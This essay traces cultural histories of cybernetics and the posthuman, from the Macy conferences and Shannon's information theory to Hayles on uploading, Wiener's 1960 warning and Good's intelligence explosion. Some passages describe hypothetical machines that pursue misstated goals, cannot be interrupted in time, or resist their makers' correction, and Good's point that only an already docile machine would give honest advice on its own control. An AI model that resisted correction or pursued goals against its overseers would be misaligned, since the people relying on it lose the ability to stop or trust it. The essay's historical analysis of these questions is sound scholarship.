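# Cultural Histories of Cybernetics and the Posthuman, and How They Read Mind Uploading and Superintelligence

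## What the cultural histories of cybernetics claim

Cybernetics is the study of control and communication in animals and machines. Its central idea is feedback, in which a system measures the effect of its action and adjusts what it does next, as a thermostat does when it switches off the heating in a warm room. The field took shape at ten conferences that the Josiah Macy, Jr. Foundation hosted between 1946 and 1953, all but one of them in New York, according to the University of Illinois Archives' *The Cybernetics "Thought Collective"*. Warren McCulloch, who studied the nervous system, chaired the meetings, and the regular members included the mathematicians Norbert Wiener and John von Neumann and the anthropologists Margaret Mead and Gregory Bateson. At first they had no settled name for their subject. *The Macy Conferences*, by the American Society for Cybernetics, lists three titles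 for the first four meetings and reports that the members adopted Wiener's word "cybernetics" only at the sixth, in March 1949. They hoped for a vocabulary that all the sciences could share, which the historian Ronald Kline, quoted in the History of Anthropology Review, calls a "universal language of information, feedback, and homeostasis". Homeostasis is a system's ability to keep its vital variables, such as body temperature, within limits.

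Since the 1980s, literary scholars and historians have argued that this vocabulary changed how people outside the field think about minds and bodies. The best-known version of this argument is *How We Became Posthuman* (1999) by N. Katherine Hayles, who has degrees in chemistry and English. By her account, the book began when she read the roboticist Hans Moravec's claim that it would soon be possible to transfer a person's consciousness into a computer. She wanted to know how someone so intelligent could believe this. For the book, she chose theorists and researchers whose work shows the conflict between arguments for ignoring the body and arguments for including it. She says she did not intend to write a history of cybernetics, and she leaves out many people who were important to it.

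### The three stories

One of the three stories Hayles tells is how "information lost its body", by which she means that people came to think of information as separate from the paper, wire or brain tissue that carries it. She accepts that engineers had good reason to talk this way, since a measure of information that ignores the medium works equally well for every medium. Her objection is to how people used the idea afterwards. About a decade after the book, in *H-: Wrestling with Transhumanism*, an essay for Metanexus, she wrote more bluntly that a definition useful for specific purposes had spread far beyond them, and that people were applying it to consciousness, where it did not belong.

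Hayles also tells the story of the cyborg, a body joined to machine parts by feedback. She follows it after the Second World War, both as something engineers built and as a figure in films and novels. The cyborg depends on the idea of bodiless information, because a designer who treats flesh and circuitry as one working system has to suppose that the same information can pass through both.

The remaining story is about how the "human" gave way to the "posthuman". Hayles uses "human" to mean one picture of what a person is, not the species. Scholars call this picture the liberal humanist subject, a self-contained individual who has a will of his own and belongs to himself. She takes her definition from the political theorist C. B. Macpherson, who described this individual as "proprietor of his own person or capacities, owing nothing to society for them". Feedback makes the picture hard to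 maintain, because if a loop of information runs through a person and out into her tools and surroundings, it is no longer obvious where she stops or whose will is at work. The posthuman, in Hayles's usage, is the view that replaces it, in which a human being is a pattern of information that can join up smoothly with intelligent machines. She counts even a biologically unaltered person as posthuman once people understand that person in this way, and she notices herself doing this when she remarks that her "sleep agent" wants to rest while her "food agent" wants to go to the shop.

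Hayles herself gives some reasons to doubt how much of this is due to cybernetics. She grants that the liberal subject was already a mind that owned a body long before computers, and she traces the habit of treating an abstraction as more real than the things it came from back to the Greeks. So cybernetics cannot have invented the separation of mind from matter. This leaves the narrower claim that cybernetics gave an old preference for mind over body a technical vocabulary, and then machines that made the preference look like common sense. Hayles adds that things could have gone differently, since other researchers at the time had rival ideas of what information was.

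### The four assumptions

Hayles describes the posthuman as a point of view and ascribes four assumptions to it:

1. Pattern counts for more than material. That life has a biological body is an accident of history, and life could do without one.
2. Consciousness, which Western thinkers long took for the seat of human identity, is a small and late product of evolution that mistakes itself for the whole show.
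3. The body is the first prosthesis that each of us learns to operate. Adding or replacing parts therefore continues something that began before birth.
4. A human being can fit together seamlessly with intelligent machines. There is no essential difference between bodily existence and a computer simulation, or between a robot's purposes and a person's.

She calls the last of these the most important, and warns that the list is suggestive rather than a definition. The warning matters because hardly anyone holds all four. Moravec, for example, can't think consciousness is unimportant, since it is the one thing he wants to save by moving it into a computer. Hayles recognizes this in her conclusion, where she argues that Moravec has kept the old liberal self intact and merely extended its privileges to include immortality. She calls this grafting of the new view onto the old one "lethal".

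So she does not oppose the posthuman as such. In the book she contrasts a nightmare, in which people regard their bodies as fashion accessories, with a dream in which they use information technology while accepting that they are mortal and depend on a material world. She told Damiani (2025), in the interview *When We Became Posthuman*, that the book had "a profound ambivalence" at its core. She said she had mostly been trying to describe what the posthuman was turning out to be, with much less emphasis on what it might become.

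Hayles's objection rests on embodiment, the dependence of thought and meaning on having a particular body in a particular place. She points out that information always has to exist in some medium, such as a printed page or a screen. That is true, but it is a weaker objection to Moravec than it may seem, since he proposed changing the medium, not doing without one. His proposal requires substrate independence, the claim that a mind depends on how its parts are organised and not on what they are made of. To refute him, a critic has to show that the change of material would alter or destroy the mind. Hayles plainly thinks it would, and asks how anyone could suppose that consciousness would come through unchanged, but her rhetorical question does not show that it would change. In a later book, *My Mother Was a Computer*, she kept her commitment to embodiment while calling for analysis that goes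 beyond "a binary view".

### Posthumanism and transhumanism

The vocabulary is muddled and regularly misleads people. Ferrando (2013), in *Posthumanism, Transhumanism, Antihumanism, Metahumanism, and New Materialisms*, complains that "posthuman" has become an umbrella term for movements with different roots and aims. According to Ferrando, the worst confusion is between posthumanism and transhumanism, which both arose in the late 1980s and early 1990s.

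Transhumanism is a movement that favours using technology to enhance or outgrow the human body and mind. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in a definition that Hayles quotes in her Metanexus essay, says it affirms "the possibility and desirability of fundamentally improving the human condition through applied reason". Its supporters have taken an interest in radical life extension, freezing the dead and moving minds into computers. Posthumanism is a body of scholarship that criticises the picture of the human as an autonomous individual who owns himself, and the assumption that humans rank above everything else. Ferrando credits its breakthrough to feminist theorists working in literary criticism in the 1990s. Herbrechter (2026), in *Eleven Takes on Critical Posthumanism*, distinguishes posthumanism, which is a discourse, from the posthuman, which is a figure that appears in it.

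The two camps also use "posthuman" to mean different things. Some transhumanists use it for a future being that our descendants may become by changing themselves radically enough. Hayles uses it for a way of thinking that was already common in 1999. A transhumanist can therefore say that nobody is posthuman yet without contradicting Hayles, who can say that many people are.

Ferrando calls transhumanism an "ultra-humanism" because it keeps the Enlightenment's trust in reason and progress and seldom considers the women, enslaved people and others who were left out when earlier generations decided what counted as human. Hayles makes a related criticism in the Metanexus essay, where she finds transhumanist writing preoccupied with the individual and with escaping death. She notes that Bostrom speaks of making cures for ageing widely available without considering population, resources or the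 cost to the young of supporting the old. This criticism is partly fair, but the definition of transhumanism she quotes also includes the study of the dangers and ethics of such technologies, and Ferrando describes a democratic wing of the movement that campaigns for equal access. The neglect Hayles describes is a tendency in transhumanist writing, and transhumanists can correct it without giving up their aims.

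### Uploading and superintelligence

Mind uploading and superintelligence come up often in these histories, and readers often assume they go together. Mind uploading is the proposed transfer or copying of a person's mind to a computer. Researchers who pursue it as a scientific project call it whole-brain emulation. Superintelligence is an AI that far exceeds the best human minds in nearly every field. Neither exists, so neither can be tested as the AI systems people use today can.

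A person can accept either mind uploading or superintelligence and reject the other. Someone may hold that a mind cannot survive the loss of its body, so that an upload would be at best an imitation of a dead person, and still expect engineers to build a machine that plans and invents better than any human, since that machine would not have to be a person. Someone else may think that copying a brain is a hard but finite engineering problem, yet doubt that intelligence can rise very far above the human level. The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge popularised the term singularity for a point after which machine intelligence changes the world faster than people can foresee. Its cause, in the words that Hayles quotes in her Metanexus essay, would be "the imminent creation by technology of entities with greater than human intelligence", which does not require anyone to be uploaded.

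Hayles sometimes fails to distinguish mind uploading from superintelligence. She opens her book with Alan Turing's 1950 imitation game, in which a judge reads typed answers and tries to tell a machine from a human being, and she calls Moravec's proposal its "logical successor". In her account, Turing wanted to show that machines can think, and Moravec wanted to show that a machine can house a human consciousness. Both men do set the body aside, but Turing's claim is about what a machine can do and Moravec's is about whether a person survives, and the second does not follow from the first. An argument that personal identity needs a body counts against uploading, but it counts against superintelligence only with the further premise that high intelligence of any kind also needs a body. Hayles herself says in the Metanexus essay that transhumanism comes in many versions and that not all of them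 depend on the assumption she attacked in the book.

A person can likewise want people to outgrow their biology and also fear the machines that might arrive first. *Are Human Enhancement and AI Incompatible?*, a post on the blog The Frailest Thing, recounts how its writer had long thought of Bostrom as one of the more enthusiastic advocates of a posthuman future, and then came across an extract from his book on superintelligence under a headline that told readers to be terrified.

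### Reading a belief as a symptom

Symptom reading means interpreting a belief as evidence about the culture that holds it, before asking whether the belief is true. Suppose parents in a small town become convinced that strangers are loitering outside the school. A sociologist reading the fear as a symptom might explain it by pointing out that a factory has closed, new families have moved in and neighbours no longer know one another. A police officer would go and check whether anyone was there. The sociologist may be entirely right about why the parents are afraid, and there may still be strangers outside the school.

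Hayles traces the fear of losing control to machines back to the belief that conscious control is the essence of being human. Her example is Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist who argued in the 1970s that judgment belongs to human beings and that people must not hand it over to computers. She hears "urgency, even panic" in his insistence, and thinks that because he saw the self this way, sharing control with a machine felt like contamination. She adds that conscious control was always largely an illusion, and cites Edwin Hutchins, who studied navigation aboard a navy vessel and saw its steering fail. The crew, using charts and pocket calculators, worked out a solution as a group before any one of them understood it. The case supports her point that people have long shared their thinking with tools, but it is weaker as reassurance, because a chart has no aims of its own and cannot work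 against the navigator.

People who make the technical argument worry that highly capable AI may pursue goals its makers did not intend and may resist their attempts to correct it. Their argument is about how such systems would behave, and they hold that it applies whatever culture the makers come from.

The writers who read uploading and superintelligence as products of a culture come from several disciplines. Literary critics such as Hayles compare novels with scientific papers and look for shared assumptions. Feminist theorists, notably Donna Haraway, ask whose bodies a bodiless mind leaves behind and who goes on doing the physical work. Ferrando credits Haraway's work on the cyborg with bringing technology into posthumanist debate. Historians of science use transcripts, letters and the accounts of surviving participants, and their dates are usually more reliable than those of Hayles,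 who has the Macy conferences running from 1943 to 1954. Scholars of religion compare the singularity with older promises of resurrection and of an end to the present age. These explanations differ, and more than one may be right. Even if they correctly explain where the wish to upload and the dread of superintelligence came from, it is a separate question whether that gives anyone less reason to worry about what advanced AI might do.

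## 1946–1953: The Macy conferences and two definitions of information

Hayles's story of how information lost its body starts with a dispute at the Macy conferences. In *Boundary Disputes*, an article she later revised for her book, Hayles (1994) reports that participants disagreed from the beginning about how to define "information." Claude Shannon, an engineer at Bell Laboratories, defined it without reference to what a message means. Donald MacKay, a British physicist, wanted a definition that took account of the person receiving the message. Shannon's definition won, and Hayles thinks its success made it easier to imagine information without a body.

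### Shannon's measure

A telephone company has to build its lines before anyone knows what callers will say over them. Shannon (1948), in *A Mathematical Theory of Communication*, therefore treated a message as one choice from a set of possible messages, and asked what a line would need in order to carry any of them. He granted that messages frequently have meaning, but he called this "irrelevant to the engineering problem". What he needed to know was how probable each message was. If a source chooses among messages with probabilities p, the average information per message is

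H = −Σ p log₂ p

where Σ means adding up the terms for all the possible messages. The unit is the bit, which is the amount of information in the toss of a fair coin.

Suppose that a lighthouse keeper telegraphs one of four reports every morning:

| Report | Probability p | −log₂ p | Code |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Calm | 1/2 | 1 | 0 |
| Wind | 1/4 | 2 | 10 |
| Fog | 1/8 | 3 | 110 |
| Wreck | 1/8 | 3 | 111 |

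Multiplying each probability by the number beside it and adding the results gives ½ + ½ + ⅜ + ⅜, or 1.75 bits. With the code in the last column, the keeper will send an average of 1.75 digits a day, because his most common report has the shortest code. If he used two digits for every report, he would send 2 a day. No code can bring the average below 1.75 without confusing some reports with others. Shannon works through the same probabilities and the same code, using the letters A to D.

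The answer would still be 1.75 if the four reports were gibberish. A report of fog and a report of a wreck count equally, though a wreck matters far more to a sailor's family. In *Brief Excerpts from Warren Weaver's Introduction*, Weaver warns readers of Shannon's theory that a message full of meaning and pure nonsense can be equivalent as regards information. He is more hopeful than Shannon, adding that the engineering might still have some bearing on meaning.

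H describes the source, not any single message. A keeper who was certain to report calm every day would produce no information, and one whose four reports were equally likely would produce the maximum, 2 bits. Ordinary language falls in between. Shannon estimated that the structure of English determines roughly half of what anyone writes and that the writer freely chooses the rest.

Shannon was wary of taking the idea outside engineering. At the eighth Macy conference, in March 1951, Alex Bavelas spoke about communication in groups, and Shannon replied that he did not see "too close a connection" between Bavelas's subject and information as engineers used the word. He suggested that Bavelas might describe information in a person's mind using "subjective probabilities". Hayles notes that it was unclear how anyone would define or calculate them.

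### MacKay's alternative

MacKay was a guest speaker at the same conference. He accepted Shannon's measure for what he called selective information, which concerns the choice of a message from a set. He argued that there was also structural information, which concerns how to interpret a message. Hayles gives the example of someone who tells a joke, gets no laugh and explains, "That was a joke." The explanation adds a distinction between jokes and serious statements that the listener had not been applying. MacKay compared selective information to choosing a folder from a filing cabinet, and structural information to adding a drawer.

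MacKay defined information as the change a message produces in its recipient. If the lighthouse keeper telegraphs news of a wreck, a harbour master who watched it happen learns nothing, while the captain's wife may learn that her husband is dead. Shannon's measure is the same for both. MacKay's definition is closer to what most people mean when they call a message informative.

Shannon's definition takes some account of the receiver. In one of his examples, a line carries 1,000 binary digits a second and gets one in a hundred wrong. Shannon calculates that 919 bits arrive each second, rather than the 990 left after subtracting the ten errors, because the receiver doesn't know which digits are wrong and would need further information to correct them. The figure therefore depends on what the receiver doesn't know, but the line's error rate determines that uncertainty, and it would be the same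 for any receiver.

To put a number on structural information, by contrast, MacKay needed a mathematical model of the receiver's mind before and after the message came. Only another mind could observe the change, a third would have to observe the second, and so on without end. This regress is the difficulty with reflexivity, the inclusion of the observer in what is described. Hayles says that these problems "no doubt explain" why electrical engineers never widely accepted MacKay's version. She is inferring their reasons, but the inference is sensible, since engineers could use Shannon's definition to work out how many digits to allow for and could not do this with MacKay's. If she is right, Shannon's definition won because it was easier to use, not because anyone had shown that MacKay was wrong about what information is.

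Hayles associates Shannon's definition with stability and MacKay's with change. In Shannon's theory, noise is whatever makes the received message differ from the one sent, so she concludes that his theory has a conservative bias and treats change as a deviation to correct. This is right about transmission, where the aim is to deliver the sender's message exactly, whatever its content. But it is misleading about the messages themselves, since a source that always repeats itself has an H of zero and the most unpredictable source has the highest H.

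### The maze machine, the homeostat and the gunner

Hayles next uses two machines and an image to show how the conference members came to describe people and machines in the same terms.

Shannon demonstrated the first machine at the eighth conference. Its sensing finger searched a grid of 25 squares for an electric jack, which Shannon could plug into any square. The machine tried the squares systematically and stored its moves so that it could repeat the ones that had worked. Shannon called it a maze-solving machine, but his audience soon called it a rat. It could also get stuck in a loop. Shannon called this a "singing condition", a phrase that McCulloch and the mathematician Walter Pitts had already used for neurosis, which they modelled with networks of artificial nerve cells. Hayles points out that the comparison works in both directions, since if a machine can be neurotic, a neurotic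 person has something like a mechanical fault.

The editors of the conference volume, Heinz von Foerster, Margaret Mead and Hans-Lukas Teuber, saw the risk. They wrote that anyone who wants to understand the organism ought to study "the organism, and not the computers". They still defended the comparison, because even its failures suggested experiments that nobody would otherwise have considered. Hayles objects that if she says a chicken is not like a tractor, she has still described the chicken in terms of the tractor. She is right, but the same is true of every comparison in science. A doctor who compares the heart to a pump can still notice that pumps do not heal. The problem Hayles has in mind arises when people stop looking for such differences, and the editors were telling their readers to look for them.

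The second machine was the homeostat, an electrical device made of four units, which the British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby presented at the ninth conference in March 1952. When disturbed, it searched through its own settings for a combination that would return it to its starting condition. One unit could stand for an organism and the other three for its environment, or the other way round. When the machine settled down, Ashby said, "Your life would be safe," because he meant it as a model of an animal, which survives only while certain variables stay within limits.

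He put the problem mathematically. If the environment acts on the organism in some way E, the organism has to find the inverse, E⁻¹, so that the two together leave it in equilibrium. He asked whether an organism could always find this inverse in highly nonlinear systems, where effects are out of proportion to their causes. Julian Bigelow, an engineer, answered, "In general, no." Pitts observed that any animal still alive has evidently found a solution. The anatomist J. Z. Young objected to the whole procedure, calling it "experimentally rather dangerous" to talk about a much simpler system with the cortex in mind.

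Hayles thinks Ashby's talk of danger and safety reflects the Second World War, and she connects the appeal of homeostasis with a wish to return to normal life. This may explain why people in 1952 liked the idea, but not why Ashby had it, because animals must stay warm enough to survive whether or not there is a war.

Hayles is more convincing about a remark Pitts made at the same meeting. He said everyone had realised by now that "as long as you definitely specify what you want the machine to do", someone can in principle build a machine to do it. She points out that if machines can do whatever people can state exactly, then what remains distinctively human is whatever resists exact statement, such as ambiguity and metaphor. The technical argument about AI also starts from Pitts's condition, since it concerns machines whose makers have not managed to specify what they want.

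The image came from John Stroud of the US Naval Electronic Laboratory, who described it at the sixth conference in March 1949. A man sits between a radar set and an anti-aircraft gun, reading one and operating the other. Engineers knew precisely how the equipment on each side of him worked, so Stroud asked, "What kind of a machine have we put in the middle?" Frank Fremont-Smith, the physician who ran the conferences for the Macy Foundation, replied that a man being studied is never only between two machines, because the person studying him affects him too. A gunner who knows that a psychologist is timing him may hurry or show off.

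Stroud answered that a human observer is a marvellous set of portable instruments, although "noisy and erratic in operation", and that one has to work with it until something better comes along. Hayles mentions that engineers at Bell Laboratories had an automatic gun director working in 1942, so a better alternative to the man in the middle already existed. Fremont-Smith became formal and told "Dr. Stroud" that he could not possibly eliminate the human being.

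It doesn't matter to Hayles which of these models was good science, because all three shaped what the members took for granted. But Stroud's description was the weaker science, because it left out a cause of the gunner's behaviour that Fremont-Smith had pointed to.

### Kubie and his colleagues

Lawrence Kubie, a psychoanalyst from the Yale University Psychiatric Clinic, took the point about observers further than most of the others wanted. According to Hayles, his presentations fill about a sixth of the published transcripts, more than those of any other participant. He held that people unknowingly reveal themselves when they use language to describe the world. In letters to other members, he interpreted what they had written as evidence of their psychological states rather than as contributions to a scientific debate, which enraged them. He was more tactful at the meetings, but the physical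 scientists remained sceptical and kept asking for reliable measurements.

Hayles asks whether the objections from Kubie's colleagues were valid or were signs of the unconscious resistance they denied. They could have been both. A physicist who complains that nobody can measure an unconscious motive may well have an unconscious motive for complaining and still be right. Kubie was giving his colleagues' arguments a symptom reading, so he could treat any protest as further evidence. Later critics would read hopes for uploading and fears of superintelligence in the same way.

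The quarrel affected the definition of information. Hayles thinks that the association with psychoanalysis "probably delivered the death blow" to reflexivity at the Macy conferences. Scientists who might have agreed to include the observer now had reason to expect that Kubie would psychoanalyze them. In her account, cyberneticians returned to reflexivity only around 1960, at the start of the second of her three waves, and in a form that did not involve the unconscious.

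### Did information lose its body?

In her 1994 article, Hayles says that Shannon's approach made information "seem disembodied". She adds that people are never disembodied, since they need eyes and a nervous system to enter even a simulated world. Her claim is about how people think, and it is hard to know whether they learned to think this way from Shannon.

The formula for H lends her some support, since nothing in it refers to a medium. The lighthouse keeper's reports contain 1.75 bits whether he sends them by telegraph or with a lamp. Shannon even describes the channel as "merely the medium used to transmit the signal". But much of his paper concerns how much a given channel can carry, and there the medium makes all the difference. For a channel with a steady background hiss, he proved that the highest possible rate is

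C = B log₂(1 + S/N)

where B is the bandwidth, the range of frequencies that the channel passes, and S/N is the power of the signal divided by the power of the noise. If a telephone line passes 3,000 hertz and the signal is 1,000 times as strong as the noise, C is 3,000 × 9.97, or about 30,000 bits a second. If the noise becomes ten times stronger, C falls to about 20,000. Nobody can beat this limit by inventing a cleverer code, except by putting up with errors. Shannon had separated the message from the medium in order to work out how good a medium the message needed.

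Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM, found another physical limit in 1961, on erasing a bit. In *Irreversibility and Heat Generation in the Computing Process*, he imagines a particle that can sit in either of two hollows, one for 0 and one for 1. Resetting the bit means getting the particle into the hollow for 1. Someone who knows where the particle is can in principle do this without losing energy. She leaves it alone if it is already in the right hollow, and otherwise she pushes it over the hump and recovers the energy as it rolls down the other side. A computer, however, normally performs the same operation whatever the bit's value, so two possible starting states lead to one final state.

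Halving the number of states open to a bit lowers its entropy, a measure of that number, by 0.6931k, where k is Boltzmann's constant. The total entropy of a closed system cannot fall, so the computer has to give off at least 0.6931kT of heat for each bit it resets, where T is the absolute temperature. At room temperature this is about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules, which Landauer admitted was negligible beside the heat from the computers of his day. Bennett (2003), in *Notes on Landauer’s principle, reversible computation, and Maxwell’s Demon*, adds that physicists generally accept the converse, that a computer could in principle avoid this heat if every step it took were reversible, because only losing information makes the heat unavoidable.

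Landauer (1991) later wrote that computation is "inevitably done with real physical degrees of freedom". This supports Hayles's point that information always needs a medium, but the physics does not favour one kind of medium over another. Landauer's argument gives the same minimum heat dissipation for a particle in a hollow as for a magnetic core, and Shannon's formula applies to any channel with the same bandwidth and the same kind and amount of noise. Moravec, who wanted only to change the medium, could accept both results, but neither settles whether a mind would survive the transfer.

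Some of the conference members knew that people could easily misapply Shannon's definition. At the seventh conference, in March 1950, Stroud said that Shannon was entitled to define a signal as arbitrarily as he liked, but that his listeners had to remember the definition was arbitrary, and that it was "rather dangerous at times to generalize". Hayles quotes this warning herself, and it suggests that any fault lay with people who generalised anyway.

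In *The Cybernetics Moment* (2015), Ronald Kline argues that information began as a measure of uncertainty and became, in popular use, a name for the data that computers store and send, according to Swann's *Information, cybernetics and the second industrial revolution*. Shannon thought "information" was the wrong word for his quantity but could not find a better one. By 1972 the word had at least thirty-nine meanings. The sociologist Daniel Bell discussed Shannon's work and then defined information as "data processing in the broadest sense". David Auerbach writes in *A Coming of (Information) Age Story*, his review of Kline in Issues in Science and Technology, that people never use the word in Shannon's technical sense in everyday life.

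This creates a problem for the claim that Shannon's definition led to the idea of uploading. H is a number that describes a source, much as average rainfall describes a town, so it makes no sense to talk of moving it out of a body. Moravec wanted to move content, the particular pattern in a particular brain. That is information in the sense of data, which does not come from Shannon's formula. Swann also doubts that one meaning simply replaced the other. The computer scientist Edmund Berkeley was already talking about "storing information" in the late 1940s, when Shannon's paper was new. On Swann's reading of Kline's evidence, the prestige of the theory and the arrival of electronic computers together made the data sense popular. If so, computers may have done as much as the Macy conferences to make information seem bodiless, since copying a file from one disk to another puts the same content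 in a different piece of material.

Hayles calls Steve Heims's *The Cybernetics Group* (1991) the best study of the conferences. Heims interviewed many participants who have since died. He was unimpressed by much of the social science, some of which seemed to him to have "only a thin scientific veneer". Hayles cites this judgment but says she wants to know how the discussions made people and machines seem alike. Kline follows the word "information" through articles, letters and institutions. Moritz Ingwersen's BSLS review of Kline's *The Cybernetics Moment* praises this documentation and recommends Hayles as a complement to it. Kline's evidence is better for showing where people picked up the idea of bodiless information. Hayles's close reading can show what a remark at a conference assumed, but dated examples from outside the room are needed to show that anyone else shared the assumption.

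Wiener fits Hayles's account better than Shannon does. He declared that "information is information, not matter or energy", and he was willing to call a person a pattern. Auerbach finds him considerably readier than Shannon to conflate meaning with measurement. But Auerbach also credits him with treating minds as belonging to embodied creatures in an environment, which is close to what Hayles accuses cybernetics of neglecting.

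## 1948–1965: Wiener's transmitted person and Good's self-improving machine

Wiener described a person as a pattern, which led him to an idea close to mind uploading. In the same years he warned that machines might do great harm by carrying out their instructions, and in 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good argued that a clever enough machine would design cleverer ones. Neither warning depends on the idea that a person is a pattern, though someone who has read Hayles might expect them to.

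### The person as a pattern

In *The Human Use of Human Beings*, a book for general readers that he revised in 1954, Wiener (1950) argued that what makes someone the same person from year to year is the pattern that homeostasis maintains, since the body keeps replacing its matter. Food and air become flesh, and the flesh later leaves as waste. By tagging chemical elements, researchers had found that this turnover was faster than they had long supposed and reached every part of the body. Wiener compared people to whirlpools in a river and wrote, "We are not stuff that abides, but patterns that perpetuate themselves."

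He then argued that a pattern is a message and that people already send messages over long distances. In principle, someone might transmit the whole pattern of a human body, including the brain and its memories, to an instrument that could "re-embody these messages in appropriate matter". Travelling by telegraph was "not intrinsically absurd", though he thought it a long way off. The genes in a single germ cell would make a message at least as long as the *Encyclopaedia Britannica*. To read the rest of the body, a probe would have to pass through all of it, destroying tissue. Keeping the body stable would also require slowing it down so far that in most cases it would die. Wiener regarded these as technical difficulties, and pointed out that a butterfly goes through about as radical a reconstruction while it is a pupa.

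The argument has a gap. Turnover shows that a person can survive the gradual replacement of her atoms by others of the same kind, in a body that never stops working, but not that she would survive being taken apart and rebuilt elsewhere. If someone drains a river and stirs up an identical whirlpool ten miles downstream, it isn't obvious that the original whirlpool has moved.

Wiener also accepted that a pattern can be copied. He saw "no inconsistency" in one individual dividing into two who share a past and then grow apart, as two computers would if an operator copied the tapes of one onto the other. But if a telegraph office in London could send a man's pattern to New York without harming him, a man with his memories would step out in New York, and the original man would still be in London and would still have to die.

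Wiener said he had brought up the telegraph to show that moving bodies is only one way of getting a message across. He also wrote, in a passage that Steve Heims quotes in his introduction to the 1989 reprint, that nobody wins a permanent victory over disorder, and that to have existed for a while is victory enough. So he held the theory of the person that uploading needs, but not the wish for immortality that later accompanied uploading.

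### Hayles on Wiener

Hayles says that Wiener's telegraph rests on the same assumptions as Moravec's proposal, and she is right that both men locate identity in a pattern. But Wiener's traveller arrives with a body that has to keep itself warm and fed, whereas Moravec's patient wakes up in a computer. Wiener never says which matter would be "appropriate", so he isn't committed to the view that any material would do.

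In her chapter on Wiener, "Liberal Subjectivity Imperiled", Hayles reads him as wanting to extend cybernetics to human beings while protecting the autonomous liberal self from what cybernetics implied about it. His own book offers good evidence for this. To show that information can travel in place of people, he imagines an architect in Europe who supervises a building in the United States by telephone and facsimile. Wiener says that a man's control, and in a sense his "physical existence", go wherever his word and his power of perception go. That blurs the edge of the body, much as Hayles says feedback does, yet one man still gives the orders. Wiener also allows that one mind might split into two, or that two machines might join to work as one, but a few pages later he opens a chapter on law in which he demands liberty for "each human being". He was even more insistent in the first edition,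 which he called "a protest against this inhuman use of human beings", meaning organisations in which orders come down from the top and nothing goes back up.

How serious the conflict is depends on which liberalism Wiener was defending. It is serious for Macpherson's individual, who owns himself, because if he divides in two, it is unclear which one is the owner. But a person can object to treating factory workers as machine parts without having a theory of what keeps them the same people over time. Hayles's reading explains why Wiener sounds uneasy, but it doesn't show that he had to choose.

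### Wiener's warning of 1960

In *Cybernetics* (1948), Wiener wrote that there was only a "very slight hope" that the new field would do enough good to outweigh its contribution to the concentration of power. He soon worried about the instructions people would give machines as well. Pessimists Archive's *The Original AI Doomer* describes an article he drafted for the New York Times in 1949, which the paper never printed, in which he predicted that machines would do what people asked for, not what they ought to have asked for.

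Wiener set out the reasoning in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960), an article for Science adapted from a lecture. He began by attacking the popular belief that a machine can produce only what someone has put into it, and that its makers can therefore always control it. His counterexample was IBM's checkers program. It scored each possible move by adding up factors such as pieces gained and freedom to move, each with its own weight. From time to time it stopped playing, went through the records of earlier games and looked for the weights that best fitted the games won. After ten to twenty hours of this, it could beat its programmer, who had chosen the factors but not the final weights.

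Wiener also thought that people in charge of a very fast machine might have a switch but no way of knowing when to use it. People control things by feedback, so a driver has to see a wall in time to brake. Wiener compared the machine's operators to patients with locomotor ataxia, who may have sound muscles but can't stand up because their limbs send back no signal about their position.

Wiener turned last to the machine's purpose. A bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity may bankrupt its owner with unsalable bottles before he learns that he should have stopped six months earlier. A machine that had learned strategy from war games might lose the country while winning on points, if the rules for winning left out something the country cared about. Wiener compared this with W. W. Jacobs's story "The Monkey's Paw", in which a father wishes for £200 and gets it as compensation for his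 son's death. He concluded that anyone who starts a machine he can't interrupt had better be sure that "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire".

The bottle factory does harm because its owner has misstated what he wants, the factory is good at doing what he stated, and he can't step in soon enough. If the factory were slower, he would notice the first full warehouse and stop it. The factory doesn't have to be conscious, malicious or cleverer than its owner to cause this harm.

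Wiener was less careful when he compared machines to slaves. "Complete subservience and complete intelligence do not go together," he wrote, and he imagined a clever Greek slave getting the better of a dull Roman master. But the Greek had wishes of his own before anyone enslaved him, and Wiener doesn't say where a machine would get any. This part of the essay is the most open to a symptom reading, because it expresses a slaveholder's fear.

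### Samuel's reply

Arthur Samuel, who had written IBM's checkers program, replied in Science that September. He insists, in extracts reproduced in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel*, that a machine is "not a genie" and has no will, and that apart from rare malfunctions "nothing comes out which has not been put in". Any intentions it seems to have are the programmer's, or are "subsidiary intentions" derived from them by rules the programmer has set. Samuel says that anyone who thinks otherwise must believe either in magic or that the human will is an illusion.

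This answers the comparison with slaves well, but it doesn't address the bottle factory, where the machine has only the intentions its owner gave it, and those ruin him. Samuel also concedes much of what Wiener needed when he refers to "subsidiary intentions." A programmer may supply every rule and still not know which subsidiary intentions will follow, just as Samuel supplied the rules of his checkers program and then lost to it.

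Samuel didn't change his mind. In *Artificial Intelligence*, Samuel (1962) called the field "neither a myth nor a threat to man". Samuel (1981) wrote to the editor of Wiener's works that Wiener had developed "an almost paranoid obsession with the dangers of automation", and that his fears had proved largely unjustified. In the same comments, he praised a calmer paper from the early 1950s, in which Wiener had said that machines threaten people as "a material embodiment of our own stupidities and shortcomings", not through any will of their own. Samuel judged this conclusion "still valid". It also fairly describes the bottle factory, so Samuel agreed with a large part of the 1960 essay even though he saw an obsession in it.

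### Good's intelligence explosion

Good was a statistician who had worked with Turing on codebreaking during the war. He first put his argument in writing in *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata* (Good, 1959), which he based on a lecture for IBM. He wrote that once machines could design better machines, people might get a Utopia or be exterminated, and that the important thing would be to give the machines "the aim of serving human beings".

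The version that later writers quote is from Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. It goes as follows:

1. An ultraintelligent machine is one that far surpasses every intellectual activity of any human being, however clever.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. An ultraintelligent machine could therefore design machines better than itself.
4. There would then "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion", which would leave human intelligence far behind.
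5. The first ultraintelligent machine is thus the last invention that people need ever make, if it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

Good's "unquestionably" is too strong. If each machine designs a successor that is 10 per cent better, the twenty-fifth successor will be more than ten times as good as the first machine. But if the improvements shrink by half each time, to 5 per cent, then 2.5 per cent and so on, no machine will be more than about 21 per cent better than the first. Good's definition allows either outcome. Either way, the machines would need to be docile, because even the first far surpasses the people who have to control it.

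Under Good's condition, people would learn from the machine how to control it, but only a machine that was already docile would give them honest advice. Its docility would have to come from somewhere else, such as the aim Good had mentioned in 1959. That brings back Wiener's problem of putting the right purpose into the machine, which neither man explained how to do.

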